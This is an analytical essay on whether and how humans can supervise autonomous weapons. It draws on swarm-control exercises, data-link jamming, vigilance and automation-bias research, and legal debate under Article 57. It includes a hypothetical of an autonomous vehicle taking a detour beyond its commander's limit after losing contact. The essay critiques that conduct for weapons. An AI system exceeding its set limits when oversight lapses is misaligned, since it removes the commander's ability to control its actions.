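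Much larger numbers come from exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in mock towns. At the last of them, in November 2021, one person on a Northrop Grumman team controlled 174 air and ground vehicles, according to Taranta and colleagues, who built the system. A rival team studied its own two trained commanders, and in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with an emphatic yes. Of 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload, 3.2 per cent fell in the overload range, and the commanders still completed their missions.

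These commanders' work differed a good deal from checking individual attacks. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, a commander would select a "play" and make minor adjustments to it, as a quarterback does in American football. The software then assigned vehicles and guided them. It was also easy to tell fighters from civilians in the exercise, because printed tags stood for both. A vehicle's camera read the tag, and the software looked up whether it meant a hostile or a non-combatant. The results are good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but they are little help in judging whether that person could catch a robot mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

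Supervisors who have to keep track of each machine seem to manage far fewer. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the fleet above a miniature landscape. The pilots stayed aware of the situation with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they shifted towards waiting for alerts. That could be sensible for inspecting buildings, but it works less well for catching targeting errors, because nothing would trigger an alert when a weapon misidentifies a bus with high confidence.

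A sudden change in the number of machines can also affect how well a person monitors them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones and asked which colour had lost one. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but when the number jumped by eight, accuracy was lower than when people saw the same number twice. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's munitions may face a similar difficulty, although supervising weapons is very different from spotting a missing dot on a home computer. Hunt and colleagues also think it is impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage in every task.

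Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that would add people instead. They recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Eleven munitions with one payload each would need 23 people under this rule, whereas the fan-out formula allowed one person to manage all eleven. The rule divides the work of watching the targets, the surroundings and the machines, so it is much closer to what verifying attacks requires. But it would also remove most of the personnel savings that make swarms attractive, and Murphy and Burke warn that too many people can make coordination inefficient.

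### When the link is slow, jammed or lost

Even a supervisor who reacts in time depends on the data link. Boulanin and colleagues report that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. The supervisor's picture of the target may also arrive late. Suppose the delay is three seconds in each direction and a bus stops beside the target five seconds before the last moment to abort. The supervisor sees the bus with two seconds left, so even if he reacts instantly, his command arrives one second too late.

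An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting radio noise that drowns out the signal. Hills and buildings can block it too. The robots that Adams and colleagues studied needed a clear line of sight to a base station and periodically lost contact in the mock town. The Northrop Grumman team let its robots relay messages to one another, which gives a signal more routes around an obstacle but may not help much if jamming covers the whole area.

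Links often fail in part. Video needs much more capacity than a short command, so the supervisor may lose the picture while he can still send an order to stop. He then has to decide whether to veto an attack without current information. If the link fails in the other direction, he may see a bus arrive but be unable to stop the attack.

A command that reaches the weapon works only if the weapon's equipment carries it out. Borghoff and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle a safety device that could reject dangerous movements, then tampered with the software that controlled the vehicle. The device prevented none of the resulting collisions when that software was responsible for enforcing its rejections, but all of them when a separate component blocked the rejected commands. The device applied automatic rules, but a human supervisor's stop command would probably also need a separate component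 to enforce it, since the software controlling the weapon may be what has gone wrong.

### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Ukraine and Russia jam each other's drones heavily. An operator is most likely to lose contact just before impact, when the drone is flying low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and may be near jammers protecting the target. Both countries have therefore fielded drones that can complete an attack on their own. The operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it. Software then follows that object in the picture and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Engineers call this terminal guidance or terminal autonomy.

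Because a person chose the target, such a drone usually falls outside the ICRC's definition of an AWS and is semi-autonomous under the American one. The operator may be able to abort the attack until the link fails. After that, the drone is much like a fire-and-forget missile, and nobody can intervene if the target surrenders or a civilian approaches. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. The software could also lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a similar one, and the drone would then hit a target nobody had approved.

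It is harder to establish how common these drones are. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind by the end of the year. Ukraine's defence ministry had planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped less than 1% of them. Other firms make similar equipment, so the true share was higher, and it may have grown since. Delivery figures also don't show how often a drone used the function, or how often it struck after losing contact.

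Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. If that is right, the V2U is an AWS, and a person is on the loop only while the link works. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone can select targets, its users may not rely on that ability.

Both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Unless the fibre breaks, the operator can see the target and change course until impact, so the army can keep the veto without losing the drone to jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag on trees or wreckage, so it cannot replace radio everywhere.

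### Choosing what happens on lost contact

Someone has to decide before launch what a weapon will do if it loses contact. Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safe functions that make a weapon stop, return to a set area or destroy itself when it malfunctions or leaves the limits its users have set. Designers can give a weapon similar functions for when it loses its link, or let it continue the attack.

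| Default | How it can protect civilians | How it can harm them |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | It spares people who have come near the target since the last human check | The munition still has to come down somewhere, and a lawful target that threatens civilians survives |
| Return | It takes the munition away from the target area | An armed munition may fly over towns, or crash on the way if its navigation also fails |
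| Continue | It may destroy a target that is about to attack civilians | The munition strikes whoever has arrived since, and nobody can correct a mistake |
| Self-neutralise | It can prevent the attack and leave no working weapon behind | Debris or an explosion can hurt people below, and a failed mechanism leaves a dangerous object on the ground |

The best default depends on what the weapon was doing when the link failed. If a munition is still searching, nobody has checked a target, so aborting is usually much safer for civilians. If a person has just confirmed that a warship is the target and the missile is five seconds away, continuing adds little risk. A ship's gun needs no radio link because its crew sit beside it, but an unattended gun that stopped whenever it lost contact would leave a base undefended.

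If a weapon aborts its attack by default when the link is lost, an enemy who can jam the link can also protect any target. This gives armed forces a strong reason to let attacks continue instead. But a force that does so for this reason gives up its veto when the link is jammed, which it expects to happen in battle.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that military machines should not depend on constant human control, partly because an enemy can disrupt continuous links. They propose that a commander state a mission's purpose and limits and let the machine work out the rest. In their fictional example, an unarmed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. A fallen tree requires a detour that adds 7 per cent to the journey. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the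 detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

For an ambulance, that is probably the right result, because waiting could kill the patient. The same rule would be much more dangerous in a weapon, because it would relax the commander's limits when she could not object, and civilians near the target might bear the risk. Delegation can still make a weapon less dependent on its link, as long as the limits on where, when and what it may attack stay fixed when contact is lost.

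*GURU* (2026) reports that in DARPA's CODE programme one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. While the aircraft were out of contact, the commander could supervise them only through instructions given beforehand.

An approval with a time limit is a compromise between aborting at once and continuing to the end. In the system that Borghoff and colleagues simulated, confirmation of a threat remained valid for 10 seconds and a person's authorisation for 15, and the software could release an interceptor only while both were valid. If the person approved after the confirmation had expired, the software could not release an interceptor until the sensors confirmed the threat again.

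A force could apply the same idea to a munition in flight. In the earlier example of the rocket launcher, the munition took four minutes to arrive and a bus pulled up after two. If the link failed after one minute and the munition could continue for only thirty seconds without contact, it would break off thirty seconds before the bus arrived. With a "continue" default, it would hit the launcher and kill the passengers. The force would have to choose the limit carefully, because a very short one would abort attacks after every brief interruption and a long one would leave more time for the surroundings to change.

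The commander chooses the weapon's default response to a lost link before she knows when the link will fail or who will be near the target. If she expects jamming, she can't count a supervisor's veto as a precaution, so the limits she sets at launch have to be strict enough without it.

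## How well people monitor and judge machine targeting

Even with a working link and a minute to act, a supervisor can protect a clinic only if he notices it and correctly judges that the weapon should not strike it. Psychologists have studied three ways people fail at this kind of work. Their attention declines during a long watch, they lose track of a process that a machine runs for them, and they accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The first two failures are mainly a problem with human-on-the-loop weapons, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor misses something. The third is the main danger with human-in-the-loop weapons, because the person approving the attack is often judging a target that software proposed.

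### Attention during long watches

In 1943 the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and had to report each time it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did occasionally. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second, after which their performance changed little.

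Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay close attention made no difference.

A watcher may report fewer targets because he has become worse at telling them from harmless events, or because he now wants to be surer before he speaks up. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms:

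d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that he reports as targets. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that he is better at telling targets from harmless events. The numbers in this example are invented, and the "target" is an error by the weapon.

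| | First half-hour | Later, if he has become more cautious | Later, if he has become less perceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors he reports | 85% | 74% | 74% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

A commander who counted only the missed errors could not tell the last two columns apart. This matters because a supervisor who has only become cautious may improve if ordered to pause the weapon whenever he is in doubt, but that order will not help a supervisor who can no longer tell the weapon's errors from its correct decisions.

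Experiments have disagreed since 1963 about whether people become less able to tell signals from noise (measured as d′) during a long watch. That year, one pair of researchers found no loss of d′ and another pair found a clear loss. Klein and Feltmate add that the watcher may have stopped looking, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. Recent evidence points away from a loss of perception. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in bias and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek regard the decline in detection over time as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though no single theory explains it.

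Supervisors also find it harder to catch errors when errors are rare. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The researchers varied how often this happened, from 2 to 36 per cent of the time. When larger discs were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them. The weapon in the earlier example makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 engagements, or 2 per cent, which is the lowest rate in the experiment. Its supervisor may therefore be less likely to report a given mistake than the supervisor of a less reliable weapon.

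Software that points out possible targets could compensate for an operator's fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested this on an undersea threat-detection task. The cues did not improve performance at times of day when people were alert, but detection with the cues held up as people tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for operators who have to distinguish threats from harmless objects.

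### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor can be alert and still not understand what he is looking at. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this by having people choose routes for a car journey with different levels of help from an expert system. At the lowest level people worked alone, and at the highest the system did everything. At the levels in between, the system recommended a route, acted once the person consented, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice. These last two arrangements closely resemble human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop weapons, respectively.

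The system then failed, and people had to choose routes by themselves. Those who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and although they had taken in the basic facts, they had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. A supervisor with this problem might correctly identify the type of a truck near the front, but not realise that it is the truck the soldiers left an hour ago. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but much weaker evidence that requiring their consent preserves understanding better than giving them a veto.

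Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear-plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between more automation and poorer awareness. Operators who know a plant thoroughly may need less practice with each decision to follow what the plant is doing. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study, however, resorted to waiting for alerts as their fleets grew. A Patriot crew may resemble the nuclear operators after months at one site, and the pilots when it has just moved into busy airspace.

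### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation. A human-on-the-loop supervisor who lets a bad attack proceed usually makes an error of omission, while an officer who approves a bad target makes an error of commission.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that an automatic system's reliability can cause people to miss its failures. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults, though it sometimes missed one. People caught about 33 per cent of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it kept changing. The problem disappeared when they had only the gauges to watch, so it seems to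 arise when people must divide their attention. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had to divide his attention in much the same way, because he was fighting gunboats as the airliner approached.

#### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on errors of commission in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

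In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people come closer to trusting it the right amount.

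The evidence for the last group is thin because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also does not necessarily show automation bias, since someone who accepts good advice and corrects a mistake changes the answer too. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so it was often sensible for them to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

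Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes, and only in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages are shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

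This is encouraging, but it does not show that knowing about AI protects officers. In the fitted model, neither AI background nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' average AI background was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the coefficients in the earlier survey, that is almost exactly where people change their answers most, although the two papers weight the scale differently. The cadets also came from one country, took part three years after the earlier survey and earned course credit. Military training may well explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they say they cannot prove it.

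#### Deciding whether to fire

People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a drone war with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

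When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online, even though it had told them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy in those trials was 54 per cent in the laboratory and 41 per cent online, compared with 72 and 65 per cent for first answers. They were somewhat less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which is the safer tendency under the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants.

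These participants had only their memory to check, because the symbol had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, the wings were visible. An officer who can look at the original video again is therefore probably better protected than one who receives only a conclusion.

But access to the evidence is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The radiologists could see the image throughout,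 but reading a mammogram takes much more interpretation than matching a wing to a guide. Identifying a blurred object that two men are lifting into a truck probably takes a similar kind of interpretation.

### Distrust of correct machines, and human error

People can also rely too little on machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. A supervisor who reacted this way could veto attacks for which the machine had chosen the target correctly.

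It is less clear how common this is in military tasks. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because only a change of answer counted as following the advice, a cadet who was right and kept his answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected the advice. The figures for wrong advice are less affected, because they count only people who changed their answer.

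Kahn and colleagues also give the *Vincennes* as an example and write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The official inquiry supports the narrower claim that Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly.

A clearer case is the American gunship attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. According to General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in the country, the aircraft had moved away from its planned position, and its targeting system pointed at an open field. The crew then chose the hospital because it roughly matched a description they had heard. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew kept to their visual identification. People selected and approved the hospital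 as a target without any software proposing it.

Human monitoring therefore has to be compared with what people and machines achieve separately. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better alone and improved it when the person was. On that evidence, a supervisor who second-guesses a good missile classifier may make identifications less accurate, unless he has information that the classifier did not receive.

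### From the laboratory to combat

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. A fielded weapon should be wrong much less often, so its operator would have less reason to distrust it and less practice at catching its mistakes. The findings on rare signals and constant reliability suggest that a real supervisor might miss a larger share of errors than these participants did. However, a trained crew would know the equipment, and might discover over several weeks that a machine's advice was no better than chance.

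Nobody in these experiments was in danger or had killed anyone by mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. Fear could make people check more carefully, or it could make them cling to the answer they already have, as the *Vincennes* crew seem to have done. The Patriot crews' poor results in the 2006 software test give little reason to assume that realism improves judgement.

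The tasks in the experiments are also simpler than the judgments the law requires. Whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy has a definite answer, but an officer may have to judge whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, or whether thirty expected deaths are excessive. None of the experiments asked participants to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

They also studied individuals, while an officer works under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. They think this explains Lavender better than hasty individual approvals do, and that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide are probably wrong. If they are right, training the officers to be more sceptical would have done little, because commanders had already accepted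 the errors when they wrote the orders.

### Which remedies have worked

**Training** reduces some errors. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), participants who were taught about automation bias and the mistakes it causes made fewer errors of commission, but no fewer errors of omission. If this carries over to weapons, such training would help an officer who approves targets more than a supervisor who must notice a problem without an alert. Professional experience also reduced the radiologists' errors, although the most experienced still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong.

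Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. Earlier work had found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it, and the warning reduced this. But the robot in the drone experiments also said it could be wrong, and most people still deferred to it.

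**Displays of uncertainty** have some support from aviation research. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave instructor pilots an aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see how the aid's confidence changed from moment to moment had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as untested, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. But the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so heeding the description could not improve anyone's results. A confidence display in a weapon would be just as misleading if it showed high confidence when the software was wrong.

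**Explanations** have mixed effects. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which studies how people choose between uncrewed vehicles with automated help, cites earlier experiments in which people used automation more accurately when they had more information about it. Accuracy improved by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow. The most effective designs had people check the advice against other evidence. In a targeting program, that might mean showing the date of the latest satellite image and requiring the officer to open the image.

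**Forced delay** makes people think before they see a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its answer, as had those in the aircraft experiments, and most of them still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is therefore not enough to prevent excessive trust, at least when people are unsure and cannot check. A delay is also impossible when a gun must fire within seconds.

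**A second reviewer** may add little if both reviewers read the same display. Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found the crews just as likely to miss events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong directions. If two people each caught 60 per cent of errors independently, together they would catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But people who read the same display tend to make the same mistake, as two Patriot batteries probably did before the F/A-18 shootdown. A second reviewer with a different source of information, such as a drone feed or a list of hospitals, should add more.

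**Breaks and limits on workload** are the best-supported measures for long watches. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise recent studies which found that interest and motivation also reduce it. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the automation's failures well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests giving a supervisor no other job.

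These measures are cheap by military standards, but they can conflict with one another. Replacing the supervisor every half-hour would keep a fresh person at the console, but each new supervisor would not have seen the previous half-hour and might not know, for example, that the truck on the screen had dropped off its soldiers. A force that rotates its supervisors would need to overlap their shifts, so that the one leaving can explain what has changed while someone else watches the weapon.

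## Whether the law requires a human to keep watching

Breaks and overlapping shifts help only if a force has someone watching the weapon. No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires this, and lawyers disagree about whether the general rules imply it. Monitoring alone may also not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. A submarine may lawfully fire a torpedo that nobody can stop at an enemy warship in an empty sea, while a munition that searches for pickup trucks around a crowded market may be unlawful even if three people follow it on a screen.

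### The case that no rule requires a person

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two professors at the US Naval War College, soon replied to *Losing Humanity*. They argue in *Out of the Loop* that the law of armed conflict does not forbid autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as a class, including those that nobody supervises.

Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the law calls for judgements that software cannot make, such as how much civilian harm a target is worth, but they argue that people make these judgements earlier. In their example, someone decides that destroying an enemy tank justifies harming at most one civilian, and the weapon does not fire if the expected harm exceeds that limit. If the fighting is so light that no civilian death would be justified, the commander does not launch the weapon. If the limit were adjustable, she could change it before launch or by radio during the mission. Schmitt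 and Thurnher compare these settings to rules of engagement and conclude that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'".

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further and thinks Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement to carry it out. He adds that weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people or better, and quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history. Jensen's reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software could do part of the checking, but a person would still need good grounds for relying on it.

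Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this problem because they leave the duties with people. They acknowledge that the weak point of their argument is the passage of time. Using a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer ago someone last programmed it, because a study of when villagers use a road, for example, may be out of date by the time of the attack. They say a commander who expects jamming should assume that launch is her last chance to make these judgements. They do not make supervision compulsory, but by their reasoning a long mission is much easier to justify if a supervisor can update the weapon's settings.

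### Enough intervention to meet existing duties

McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022) that IHL does not specify any type or degree of human intervention, but that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they normally bear in an operation. To do so, they need enough information about the attack and the surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does.

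McFarland thinks the responsible person's job with an autonomous weapon is to manage risk, which means watching for developments that would make a breach of the law unacceptably likely and responding to them. Some of the risks are specific to these weapons. Their control software is complex and tends to fail in situations its developers did not plan for, and if nobody can intervene, the failure may continue unchecked.

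The test does not require constant watching. McFarland notes that armed forces already use unattended mines and missiles that nobody can guide in flight. But it is unclear which duties count as normal for a new weapon. A crew that switches from artillery shells to an autonomous munition loses nothing, because it could never call a shell back, but a crew that switches from a Reaper drone, with which it could watch a truck and move the laser until the last few seconds, loses a means of protecting civilians. A commander who has both the munition and the Reaper should probably be judged against the Reaper, since the law requires all feasible precautions.

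### Whether an attacker has to look

The argument for a duty to keep watching rests on two parts of Article 57, the obligation of constant care and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. In *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, Jenks and Liivoja (2018) argue that constant care is binding by itself and not merely a preamble to the list of precautions. They adopt an expert group's description of it as a positive and continuous duty that requires due diligence. A commander who checks the area only once, in the first minute of a forty-minute search, can hardly meet a continuous duty.

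Yet constant care can also favour machines over human control. Jenks and Liivoja suggest that if driverless military vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely driven ones, a state that owned them might have to use them. Their example is unarmed vehicles, but the same reasoning could apply to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes unsupervised. Constant care requires a continuing effort to protect civilians, and human monitoring is only one way to make that effort. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, apply the duty to biased software, and someone watching a single attack might be unable to detect the bias.

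The duty to cancel applies once it "becomes apparent" that an attack is unlawful. That phrase does not itself oblige anyone to find out, but Article 57 also requires constant care and everything feasible to verify targets, so a commander could not convincingly claim to escape the duty by switching off the video feed. If a force has a camera over the target and a person free to watch the picture, leaving the screen unattended almost certainly breaks the law. The argument that the force broke the law is much weaker if it has no such camera. Jenks and Liivoja treat it as an open question whether states must develop or buy technology to comply.

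Designers could also program a munition to break off an attack when its camera detects a crowd. If this worked reliably, the commander would have met part of the duty without a human watching, because she would have arranged for the attack to stop. But the munition would respond only to dangers its programmers had foreseen, so it might not break off an attack that endangered a clinic in a tent.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can call back

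Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar beside a road that buses use. She has two munitions with the same range and warhead, but only one has a data link that would let someone abort the attack.

The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm applies here, and Schmitt and Thurnher regard it as the key to the controversy. In their view, the law forbids using an AWS if it would probably cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled weapon that is as likely to succeed and does not put its operator at significant risk. By that reasoning, the commander would breach the duty by choosing the munition without a link, unless she had a good reason, such as heavy jamming. This would be true even if no bus came, because the duty concerns how she prepares the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher would also require outside help with identification, such as a drone sent ahead to locate enemy forces,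 if it was feasible and measurably improved the result.

So two of the best-known opponents of a general requirement for human involvement end up with a rule that would often require human control. The same rule may also require a commander to choose an unsupervised weapon if it would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

This rule has a gap because it compares only weapons that are readily available. If a government buys only munitions without links, its commanders never get to choose between those and munitions with links. The legal review before fielding may not catch the problem either, since Schmitt and Thurnher say such reviews generally leave out precautions and proportionality, which depend on the circumstances of each attack.

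The law therefore seems to require monitoring for some attacks and not for others. A commander who activates a gun for ninety seconds over open sea can be fairly sure that her assessment will still hold when the gun stops. She usually can't be that sure if she sends a munition over inhabited land for forty minutes. She then has to arrange for someone to watch and intervene, restrict the weapon enough that she can rely on her assessment, or choose another weapon.

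### What a supervisor cannot repair

Suppose the commander instead sends the munition to the crowded market, with a target profile that fits any pickup truck. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, it is indiscriminate before the supervisor does anything. Even if he vetoes every strike on a civilian truck and nobody is hurt, she has still launched an attack that the munition could not direct at a specific military objective.

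She could reply that the supervisor was part of her method, and that he and the munition together could tell an enemy truck from a trader's. This is a good argument if the munition needs his approval for each attack. If he has only a veto, the argument depends on how many mistakes he catches. In the earlier example with invented rates, the supervisor stopped an average of 8.4 out of 20 wrong attacks, so a commander who expected that result would know that most wrong attacks would go ahead.

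Human Rights Watch goes further. It treats a weapon with merely nominal supervision as fully autonomous and wants it banned. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly warned in a 2013 report that a supervisor's power to override a robot may be limited in practice, because the robot decides too fast and the supervisor cannot access the information behind the decision.

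Schmitt and Thurnher reject Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons, but they distinguish Patriot and Aegis from such weapons only because a person who can override them "carefully monitors" their operation. If nobody monitors carefully, or the override always comes too late, that difference disappears. Schmitt and Thurnher would then ask whether the weapon's other limits were enough to make its use lawful, while Human Rights Watch would prohibit it. On either approach, a commander cannot count a supervisor as a precaution if the supervisor could not have changed the outcome. A force could test whether the supervisor makes a difference by running the same simulated attacks with and without one and counting the mistakes.

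### What limits can do without a watcher

Commanders can also prevent mistakes by restricting what a weapon may attack, where it may search and for how long. Suppose an average of three civilian vehicles an hour enter a munition's search area and fit its target profile, and the munition attacks every one it finds.

| Arrangement | Average number of civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|
| Forty-minute search, no supervisor | 2 |
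| Forty-minute search, with a supervisor who stops 42% of wrong attacks | 1.16 |
| Ten-minute search, no supervisor | 0.5 |
| Ten-minute search, with the same supervisor | 0.29 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the supervisor's success rate, which comes from the earlier example. They illustrate why a limit can be more effective than a human supervisor. A limit also doesn't depend on a person's attention or a radio link. A narrower target profile could be even more effective, since a munition that attacks only objects emitting a particular military radar signal would ignore all of these vehicles.

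Limits such as a shorter search mean that the munition finds fewer lawful targets, and they protect civilians only against dangers that someone foresaw. A shorter search reduces the chance that refugees will stop beside the radar while the munition is active, but if they do, only a person or a suitable automatic rule can stop the attack.

### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Wood (2026) bases a general defence of AWS on this kind of reasoning. Wood answers critics who say these weapons cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones by arguing that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A grenade can't distinguish anything, so the people who use it have to know its limits and act accordingly.

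This is persuasive for most existing AWS, because they attack objects such as tanks, missiles and ships, which software can often recognise. Wood is perhaps too confident about aircraft. He says they are easy to identify because military aircraft fly faster than airliners and carry identification equipment, but the British Tornado's equipment had failed when a Patriot battery shot it down.

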